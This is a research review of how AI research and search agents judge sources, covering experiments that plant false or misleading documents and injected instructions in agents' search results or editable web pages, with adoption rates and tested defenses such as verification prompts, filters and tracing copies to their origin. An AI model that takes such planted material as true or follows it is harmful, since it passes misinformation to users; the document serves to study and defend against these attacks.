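The agents in Yang's experiment had good reason to use their prior knowledge, and their priors were sensible. Alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer, and an apparent link between vaccination and throat cancer in one set of health records would probably have some other explanation. The agents were wrong about vaccination only because Yang had built the harm into the data. Yang also asked them for a conclusion "in your best causal interpretation", which encourages an agent to use what it knows.

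Yang replies that the person who delegated the task can't see the agent's prior, and may have wanted to know what this particular evidence shows. Suppose the data multiply the odds of harm by nine. An agent that began with a 0.05 probability of harm ends at 0.32 and answers "no". A user who began at 0.50 should end at 0.90, but receives only the "no". If the user assumes this answer is based on the data alone, and that such answers are right 90% of the time, the user ends at 0.10. A user who expects the agent to have a prior can still guess it incorrectly.

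Stating the prior would solve this problem, because a user who knew the agent had moved from 0.05 to 0.32 could work back to the factor of nine. But knowing the prior would not be enough if the agent had also chosen its analysis based on the result. Suppose each possible analysis is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and an agent that expects no harm tries up to five, stopping at the first that finds no harm. If the harm is real, the agent will still report none 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single analysis. Its report of no harm then changes the odds by a factor of about 2.4 instead of nine. To correct for this, the user would also need to know which analyses the agent discarded and its rule for stopping.

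## Research agents given false documents

The beliefs Yang's agents held about alcohol and vaccination affected how they judged data. If such beliefs also determined which documents an agent trusts, the agent would be hard to mislead on subjects it knows. Misinformation researchers often test something close to this by placing a false document among an agent's sources and counting how often the final report endorses the false claim. The meaning of that count depends on whether the agent already had a view on the claim.

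| | Report endorses the false claim | Report does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believed the opposite | The agent trusted a source that contradicted it, so its trust did not simply follow agreement | The agent may have reasoned well, or it may have trusted circularly |
| Agent had no view | Says little about circular trust, because the agent had no belief to defend | The agent relied on something else, such as other sources or signs of poor quality |

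Suppose a reader has no view on a yes-or-no question, trusts a source at 0.80 as in the running example, and reads the source's false answer. Under the Bovens–Hartmann model, the reader should then be 90% sure of that answer. A reader who began 95% sure of the opposite should be only 32% sure of it. The first reader is badly misled, but only because its initial trust in the source was too high.

### One misleading document

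*Is Deep Research Reliable?* reports the fullest experiment of this kind. The study used 100 research tasks and two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run on three language models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) for six combinations. It also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. Each task had one specific false conclusion, which the researchers checked by hand against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work. A language model wrote documents supporting that conclusion. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, so quoting or rebutting it did not count. An AI judge made these decisions and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

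None of the six combinations reached the false conclusion without a false document, but they adopted it in 54.7% of reports on average when given one. Further documents making the same claim added little, with the average at 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. Gemini's rate rose more, from 27% with one document to 54% with three, before levelling off.

These rates depend both on whether an agent found a false document and on how it responded to it. In the main comparison, which used up to three false documents, the six combinations retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks. When they did, they endorsed its conclusion 51% to 81% of the time.

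The 0% without false documents shows that the agents never reached the false conclusions on their own, not that they believed the opposite. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's direction is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a setting added to a chemistry program in 2024 solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. A model may know the program well and still have no belief about a setting that nobody had mentioned before. Other false conclusions directly contradicted authoritative evidence, so an agent might already have believed otherwise, but the researchers didn't measure what the agents believed beforehand. The 54.7% therefore shows that agents are easy to mislead, but reveals little about whether their trust is circular.

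### Authority, style and timing

The researchers also varied how the documents looked while keeping the false conclusion the same. The table shows how often reports adopted it.

| Document | Average of the six combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
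| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

The institutions were invented and had no track records, so the agents must have judged them by their names and descriptions. The effect of style is less clear, because a paper also contains more detail than a post. Even so, both results suggest that the agents' trust depended partly on appearance. Gemini almost stopped adopting the conclusion when the source sounded obscure, although an obscure source can be right.

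The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when these documents came first and 64.5% when they came last.

Timing mattered far more. The average was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. WebThinker resisted early documents better than DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%) but did slightly worse with late ones (87.7% against 83.3%). Its early advantage probably came from later research displacing the false material, since it was no better at rejecting false documents that arrived just before it wrote the report.

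The study's best evidence about circular trust is the result for false documents that the agent received late in its research. By then the agent had done most of its research and had probably begun to form an answer. If it defended conclusions it had already reached, it should have been hardest to mislead at this point, but it was easiest to mislead. However, the earlier research may not have covered the particular false claim, in which case the agent had no conclusion about it to defend.

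### Judged misleading, then believed

Five language models with access to search had judged every document in the study to be misleading. The researchers revised or dropped any document that even one model thought genuine, so this agreement doesn't show how good models are at spotting false documents in general. But the five included all three models that ran the open-source agents, so the agents adopted conclusions from documents that their underlying models had judged misleading. The obvious difference is that the judges had to check one document, while the agents had to write a report. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap with impossible statistics.

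The researchers tested two defenses on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either, the three models adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports. The instruction alone lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and the checking agent alone to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, with a lowest rate of 15%, but for Intern-S1-Pro the combination gave 62%, worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

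*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents using 17 models on 300 harmless questions, adding one unreliable page to the real search results for each question. The cases covered five kinds of harm, including misinformation, hidden advertising and instructions planted in a page. The researchers counted how often the agent's answer showed the intended harm.

The highest rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini when it received the results of one search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could search for itself and to 57.4% when it worked as a multi-step research agent. Misinformation, which is hard to verify, succeeded most often. In the multi-step version, it succeeded 57.1% of the time on average across models, compared with 10.5% for planted instructions. Models seem to have learned to ignore commands in a web page better than they have learned to doubt its claims.

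When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini solely as a filter for unreliable pages, it caught 44.2% of them. As an agent, it was misled in 90.5% of cases. If both figures apply to the same cases, then in at least 34.7% of them (90.5 + 44.2 − 100) the model followed a page that it could have recognised as unreliable if asked. But the filter missed more than half of the unreliable pages, so getting the agent to use this ability would solve only part of the problem. Filtering roughly halved the rate at which the agent was misled, while a reminder in the prompt did little.

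SafeSearch provides almost no evidence about circular trust, because its false events are dated after the models' training ended. The agents could have had general expectations about such events but no knowledge of them.

A model can also become better at resisting bad evidence without becoming better at recognising it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compared models that searched step by step with models that received all the pages at once. Searching made models less likely to recommend a fake brand, but it didn't consistently make them better at identifying the unreliable evidence.

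### Stopping at the easy answer

Agents may also adopt a false claim because they stop looking. *DRNOISE* (2026) set 100 tasks whose answers an agent had to work out from several records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and made all its March deliveries on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%.

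GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every task, but it searched an average of 4.5 times when the false summary was present, compared with 7.1 times when it wasn't. When the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. It could weigh the summary against the records but usually didn't collect enough of them. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score only from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the run used for these tests. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67.

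The records were invented, so the agents had no stored answer and the conflict was between documents. The same is true of *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), a larger test in which a single false article at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 could answer from memory in at least two of four attempts. This was sensible for studying how agents use evidence, but it also removed the questions that could have tested for circular trust.

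### Pages that anyone can edit

The adoption rates above describe what happens after a false document reaches an agent. How often agents encounter false documents depends partly on which pages they use. Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results as content farms or similar sites. A page on a well-known platform can also be unreliable if anyone can add to it.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much agents depend on user-generated pages, including those on Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research systems and two commercial ones. They could see every page the open-source systems retrieved, but only the citations from the commercial ones.

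| System | What the team could count | Share from editable pages |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Pages retrieved | 16.7% |
| STORM | Pages retrieved | 18.7% |
| OmniThink | Pages retrieved | 23.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Citations | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Citations | 0.4% |

The same pages also came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about products, so a single altered page could affect many reports. The shares are probably higher than for ordinary questions, because the team chose topics on which people often ask each other for advice, such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription. OpenAI's low figure may mean that its system avoids these pages, or only that it doesn't cite them.

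Removing all such pages would prevent this kind of manipulation, but the team found that it also made the reports worse. Removal would also be a crude way to assign trust, since a forum may be the best source on how to cancel a subscription. The team also simulated false additions to the web, and agents often repeated them. But the additions promoted fictional products and businesses, so the agents had no existing beliefs about them.

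According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 security studies, most research systems have no separate mechanism for judging how credible a source is and generally leave this to the language model. The review found no study that had tested false web content from end to end on a commercial product. The Gemini test in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* came close, but the researchers supplied the documents as local files.

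### When the agent had something to defend

A few experiments come closer to testing agents that have beliefs of their own. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tested models on questions without search, then let them search an environment from which the researchers had removed every page supporting the right answer. The models' average score fell from 26.1 to 6.2, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0. The models gave up right answers merely because they couldn't find support for them, which is the opposite of circular trust. However, some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, because the score counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.

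Dong and colleagues also compared the agent's answers to 1,000 health questions with and without search, this time without planting any pages. Search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Many of the pages may have supported the agent's original answers, so the 954 unchanged answers aren't evidence of stubbornness.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 540 false claims about invented things, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. In each group of six agents, one promoted a claim in messages and articles, while the others searched, talked and gave their verdicts over ten rounds. When asked alone, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. In groups, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the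 model and on which agents could talk to each other.

The agents could also answer that they were uncertain, so a low rate of acceptance at the start doesn't prove disbelief. The impossible claims are more informative because general knowledge should rule them out. Four Qwen models still accepted 82.4% of them, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible claims. Knowledge of the subject also gave some protection, as the Qwen models accepted 72.4% of false claims in mathematics but 98.1% in commerce. If these agents had believed only sources that agreed with them, they would have accepted hardly any impossible claims. But pressure within the group may explain part of the effect, and the Claude models accepted far fewer claims overall (35% for Sonnet 5 and 40% for Opus 5).

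Another way to study prior knowledge is to disguise a real event. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents on rumours about real events and on versions with the names changed. GPT-4.1-mini recognised 44.5% of the real events and 5.5% of the disguised ones. The agents' final accuracy was higher on the disguised events, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity protected them from rumours. However, the researchers had also rewritten the stories, so the names weren't the only difference. Changing only the names, with the rest of the text fixed, shifted beliefs less than changing which system had written the story.

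These results count against the simplest version of circular trust, in which a model believes whatever agrees with its existing beliefs and rejects everything else. A weaker version, in which agreement is one of several influences, could still be true. To detect it, an experimenter would have to record an agent's beliefs and its trust in each source before the false document appears, as in the tests proposed earlier for single models.

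### Trust set by hand

In all of these experiments the agents decided how far to trust a source. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) set the level of trust themselves and kept everything else the same. Their agents were simple deterministic programs, not language models, that drew water and dug and hauled ore in a simulated mining settlement. At a fixed moment, an outside informant told all five agents about a load of ore that didn't exist.

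| Trust in the informant | What happened to the claim | Futile attempts in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (+0.6) | All five agents accepted it | 961, 837, 877 |
| No trust check | All five agents accepted it | 884, 992, 897 |
| Negative (−0.5) | All five agents rejected it | 0, 0, 0 |

The agents that accepted the claim spent the rest of the simulated week trying to act on it. The simulation rejected every attempt, so the false claim never affected the official record, but the agents didn't use the rejections to revise their belief or their trust. Any positive degree of trust had the same effect, because an agent stored the claim with a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, but the rule that chose its actions didn't depend on the weight.

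The experiment isolates the effect of trust on belief, which is the second half of the circle. It doesn't test the first half, the effect of agreement on trust, because the researchers set the trust levels and the agents had no earlier belief about the ore. The distrustful agents rejected the false claim because they rejected whatever the informant told them, not because they detected that it was false. They would have rejected a true report of ore just as firmly.

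## Estimating reliability from agreement among sources

Outside a simulation, nobody sets an AI system's trust by hand, so the system has to work out how far to trust each source. If it judges sources by its own beliefs, its trust may become circular. It could instead check how well each source agrees with the others. For example, someone who has never visited a city can notice that five of six guidebooks put the museum on the same street while the sixth puts it elsewhere, and trust the sixth a little less about restaurants. In principle, this method doesn't depend on the reader's own opinion.

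### How RA-RAG scores its sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a RAG system on this idea and named it RA-RAG, for "reliability-aware". They rejected an earlier method that used the model's own knowledge to judge documents, because the purpose of RAG is to make up for gaps in that knowledge. RA-RAG instead starts with a set of checking questions, and nobody has to know the answers. For each question, a language model reads one source's documents at a time and writes the answer they support, or "I don't know" if they don't cover the matter. The system then estimates reliability as follows:

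1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer. The answer with the largest total wins.
3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Turn each score w into a new weight, N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when they settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

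One test question was when season 8 of the series *Shameless* would return. Of six simulated sources, two answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG answered 2017 because it weights sources by their estimated reliability. It had estimated the reliability of the two sources that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them a combined weight of about 1.5, and the reliability of the source that answered 2017 at 0.89, which gave it a weight of 4.3.

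In simulations with sources of mixed quality, RA-RAG beat both majority voting and standard RAG, and did about as well as a version that was given each source's true reliability. But the simulated sources differed only in their reliability and how many questions they covered, so the simulations didn't test what happens when sources copy one another. Hwang and colleagues also checked the claims of two politicians and one account on X against Google News. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, and the true ones were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news search may simply have found the site's published verdicts.

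A model's own beliefs can still affect the vote when it reads the sources. If it writes what it already believes instead of what a document supports, the same false belief can be recorded as the answer of several sources and win. Hwang and colleagues use a filter that replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". Prior beliefs can still matter when the reading is faithful. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible.

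### Google's earlier version

Researchers at Google had already tried a similar loop on a far larger scale. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) extracted 2.8 billion statements from the web, such as a person's nationality. Their method first assumes a default accuracy of 80% for every source. It then calculates how probable each statement is, given which sources make it, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps.

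Many apparent errors came from the extraction programs, so the team estimated extraction errors separately. In their example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 votes for each nationality.

The team had enough statements to score 119 million pages. They examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. PageRank is Google's link-based measure and mostly reflects popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Agreement on facts therefore measured something other than popularity.

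When the method started from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of the flat 80%, its squared error fell by roughly half, from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that gain was automatic because more than half of the answers used in the test also came from Freebase. The formulas treated sources as independent, and the team acknowledged that the problem of detecting copies among billions of sources was unsolved.

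### When the loop finds the truth

Both methods evaluate claims by their sources and sources by their claims, which is also circular. This can work because independent sources tend to make different mistakes, so they are most likely to agree on the truth.

If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right 84% of the time, so it makes sense to score each source against the majority answer. If each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and this scoring rewards the sources that are most often wrong. The system can't tell from agreement alone which case it is in, because five sources that are right 70% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as five that are right 30% of the time. Questions with more possible answers help, provided that the wrong sources don't favour the same wrong answer.

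The system also needs enough questions that several sources answer. In RA-RAG's simulations, each source answered about 120 of the 200 checking questions. With that many, a source with a reliability of 0.90 will usually score within five or six percentage points of 90%, provided the winning answers are right. With only five questions, a single mistake lowers the score by 20 points. In Google's data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five statements, so the team tried pooling small pages from the same site.

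### Five sources, three of them alike

Copying can make the loop fail even when there are plenty of questions. Suppose five websites each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Two do their own research and each get 90 right. A third gets 60 right, and the last two copy it word for word. The three sites with identical answers are a majority, so the copied site's answer wins every vote.

| Site | True reliability | Score after the first vote | New weight |
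|---|---|---|---|
| Copied site and its two copies, each | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Independent sites, each | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.9 |

An independent site matches the winning answers on about 54 questions where it and the copied site are both right, and on 4 where both are wrong. It loses points on the other 42, even though it was right on 36 of them. In the next vote, the copies outweigh the independent sites by 12.0 to 3.8, so the same answers win and the scores stay the same. The system will be right 60% of the time, although either independent site alone would be right 90% of the time. More questions would only make the scores more precise.

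If the system counted the three identical sites as one, the majority would be right 92% of the time. The copied site would score about 0.67 and the independent ones 0.91, which is close to their true reliability.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same failure when the sources were language models. In the study, 13 agents built on five open models answered MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Six agents were versions of Llama 3.2 and scored 43% to 49%, while four were versions of Qwen2.5 and scored 76% to 83%. Established methods that score sources by agreement ranked the Llama group as the most reliable, and the answers these methods chose were less accurate than those from a simple majority vote.

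Berti-Equille's remedy gave each group of related agents about one vote in total. This method was 71.6% accurate on 160 questions, compared with 62.4% for majority voting, but its advantage was smaller on 10,000 questions (70.7% compared with 67.4%).

To do this, a system must work out which sources depend on each other. Shared mistakes seem the best clue, since independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same odd error. However, a system that doesn't know the answers has to count whatever loses the vote as a mistake, so if the copies win, they appear to have made no mistakes. Berti-Equille therefore grouped agents by their base model or by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong. The second method would work for the five websites, because the copies always agree while the two independent sites agree 82% of the time. But two independent sites that were each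 right 99% of the time would agree on 98% of questions and look much like copies.

Discounting agreement can therefore penalise accurate agents. Across 2,852 combinations of agents on four benchmarks, discounting helped when the largest related group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when that group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without known answers. With just 20 known answers, picking the best agent beat every voting method on three of the four benchmarks.

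In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the risk by making consistency with other documents only one of five criteria for a document's credibility. They acknowledge that this criterion may favour a wrong majority, and found that removing it lowered accuracy in choosing sources by only 2.1%.

### Repetition without a vote

Repetition can sway language models even when no program counts votes. Schuster and colleagues showed this with the same 13 open-weight models that had ranked governments above individuals. They paired a table of facts from a government agency with a contradictory one from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared. The middle column shows how much the models' preference changed, on average, compared with when the claim appeared once with one user's name.

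| Social media claim | Change (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once, naming two users | 6.17 | Government |
| Shown twice, each time from a different user | 33.90 | Social media |
| Shown twice, both times from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

A second user making the same claim adds some evidence, but repeating the first user's claim doesn't. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the additional source. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced this effect but mostly didn't restore their original ranking.

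Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original model did when each table appeared once, even if one table was repeated, and added a prompt to consider credibility. When a government table was set against an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. For governments against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, although the training had used only newspapers and private persons. The method preserves the model's original ranking of sources, whether or not it is justified. It also solves a simple case, since a program could easily delete identical tables.

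News copies are harder to spot because they appear under different names. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models accepted false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, a small Microsoft model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Neither model's rate changed significantly when it was told that the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three reprints, but none when told they were reprints. When the three reports said the same thing in different words, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when told that they were rewrites of one story.

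### Copies that end the search

Copies can also push the original source out of a search agent's results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. The questions took several steps to answer, so an agent had to read one article to learn what to look up next. It could search up to four times and saw three passages per search.

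Yang and colleagues found that eight copies made the agents switch to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions each had answered correctly without the copies. But in results for three of the agents, the number of copies mattered little once an agent had found the original passage.

| | One false copy | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the original passage | 53–72% | 20–31% |
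| Followed the false claim after finding it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Followed the false claim without finding it | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Agents may have found the original more often on easier questions, which would exaggerate the benefit of finding it. Still, the copies clearly shortened the search. For Search-R1, an agent trained by rewarding correct answers, searches per question fell from 2.49 to 1.89 with eight false copies and to 1.91 with eight true ones. It seems to stop as soon as a passage states an answer. Its training also made it four to five points more likely to follow false copies than the model it started from.

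Removing near-duplicates from the results didn't help, because deleting seven of eight copies still leaves one false passage and no original. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim 63.0% of the time with the duplicates removed and 58.8% without this defence. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, lowered that rate to 22.8% against eight copies but only to 41.7% against three.

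EchoSpec trains the agent to search past copies of a claim to the original source. Yang and colleagues first trained the model on examples of such searches. They then rewarded correct answers backed by the original passage, penalised wrong ones, and gave nothing for declining an answerable question. Some training questions came with copies of the true answer and others with copies of a false one, in the same wording, so the agent couldn't succeed by judging style or counting copies. With eight false copies, the trained Qwen model followed the false claim 28.9% of the time, or 12.8% with TrustRAG added. But it found the original only 25.8% of the time and answered just 16.7% of all questions correctly, up from 5.5%.

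### When related reports still add something

Two reports with a common source can still contain different information. Two journalists may read the same court record, and one may notice something the other missed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how well models handle this, using two sources that each produced three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source varied from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they always agree. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and how far they should move a reader who starts at a probability of 0.50.

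| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Belief after the three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The prompts stated the dependence and which reports shared a source. With this information, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. Telling them to count only the earliest report from each source made their answers less accurate wherever the later reports carried information. At a dependence of 0, it raised their average squared error by 0.044, about a third of the unavoidable error. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, so the same instruction reduced its error by 0.030 at full dependence but increased it by 0.030 at a dependence of 0. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting belief, and the instruction reduced its error by 0.014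 at a dependence of 0, although the model rarely followed it.

The stronger models can therefore avoid this kind of double counting when they know how the reports are related, but real documents seldom include that information. Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when Shao and colleagues gave them numbers for the dependence. When the dependence was described only in words, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the exact answer depended on the missing numbers.

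### Tracing claims to their origin

Tracing a claim means following each report back to whoever first established or invented it, then counting reports with the same origin as one. This breaks the loop because a system can often discover that one article copied another without knowing whether either is true. A claim then can't become the standard for judging other sources just because it was copied many times.

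In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and was missing many matching articles. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content.

They then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each detected chain of copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. However, phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer.

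Comparing wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles rewritten by three language models (200 per model). The team therefore added a second test, which checked whether a later report named any people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. This test separated the machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source with another article.

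In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material made the final decision. The study suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added. Later agents could then tell whether an interpretation had independent support or had only been repeated.

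Tracing fails when outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other, because their reports look independent. Metales and colleagues leave this problem open. Tracing also can't settle a dispute between two origins. If only one of the two independent websites in the earlier example had existed, counting the copied site once would leave one vote on each side. The two remaining sites would agree on 58% of the questions, so both would get the same score, even though one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

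## Judging a source apart from its conclusion

Tracing can show that two reports have separate origins, but not which origin to believe. For that, a reader needs to know how reliable each source is, and has to work it out without using the belief in dispute. The aim is to fix an estimate of reliability before the disputed claim can affect it, and then to let the claim count once. If H is the belief in dispute, R the source's reliability and c its claim, the reader should calculate

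P(H, R | c) ∝ P(c | H, R) · P(H) · P(R | record and method)

The last factor must not depend on c or on the reader's opinion of H, which is close to what the Independence principle requires. The claim can still lower trust in the source through the first factor, as long as the reader doesn't count it twice.

### Four steps and an example

1. Hide the conclusion, along with any details that give it away.
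2. Grade the source on its record and the document on its method.
3. Record the grade and the reader's own prior before revealing the conclusion.
4. Reveal the conclusion and revise belief and trust together, using the recorded figures.

For example, a reader thinks Wolf is still governor of Pennsylvania, but a news page names Shapiro and links to the state government's website. A program blanks out the name, the photograph and the date of the inauguration, so the grader sees only which site published the page and that the page links to an official record.

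Suppose the site's earlier claims about officeholders were right 18 times out of 20 when it linked to an official record, and 12 times out of 20 when it didn't. Which track record applies therefore depends on the site's method. As in the earlier table, 18 right out of 20 gives a trust of 0.86. The reader writes down this figure and the prior of 0.60 for Wolf that allows for turnover in office.

When the reader then sees Shapiro's name, its belief in Wolf falls to 0.19 under Olsson's formula, while its trust in the site stays at about 0.86. If the grader had seen the name first and lowered the site's rating to 0.60 because of it, the reader's belief in Wolf would have fallen only to 0.50.

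The procedure doesn't correct an overconfident prior. A reader who started at 0.95 would end at 0.75 and keep the wrong answer. A second independent site with an equally good record would then lower that reader's confidence to 0.32.

The available evidence concerns the steps separately. None of the experiments below runs all four together.

### Hiding the conclusion

The psychologist Michael Mahoney showed in 1977 that human experts have trouble judging a method when they can see its results. For *Publication Prejudices*, he sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. When the results contradicted their own theoretical views, the reviewers were much harsher on the manuscript and noticed an accidental inconsistency in the text far more often. A surprising result can be a reason to suspect an unreported error, but it doesn't make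 the described procedure any worse.

Some journals now use results-blind review. In its best-known form, the registered report, reviewers judge the question and the planned method before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Blind review may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses. A registered plan also leaves researchers less freedom to choose an analysis because they like its result. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, reducing that freedom narrowed the gap between labels but didn't close it.

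One could try telling a language model to ignore a source's conclusion. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions to ignore a person's race and gender. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied these details. They then compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt left the details out. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, where 0 would mean that including the details didn't change the model's answers.

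| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the bias for or against particular groups, but they moved the answers further from the blind ones. Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model, then showing the copy's answer to the original, worked better. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, which brought them closer to the blind answers than they were with no instruction.

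Two details of the experiment matter for source grading. First, the models were poor at redacting text. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of the prompts it wrote for its copy, and GPT-4.1 in 33%. Second, the models sometimes overruled the copy. In 60 disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A model that can revise a source's grade after seeing the conclusion might likewise favour its own beliefs, so step 3 fixes the grade first. Christian and Mazor didn't test this, since they hid facts about people rather than a document's findings.

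### Hidden authors and hidden conclusions

Peer review usually hides names rather than results, and audits of language models as reviewers have mostly examined the effect of names. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from a leading scientific journal, with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious universities nearby. Showing the authors' identities lowered the model's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of its average. Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field.

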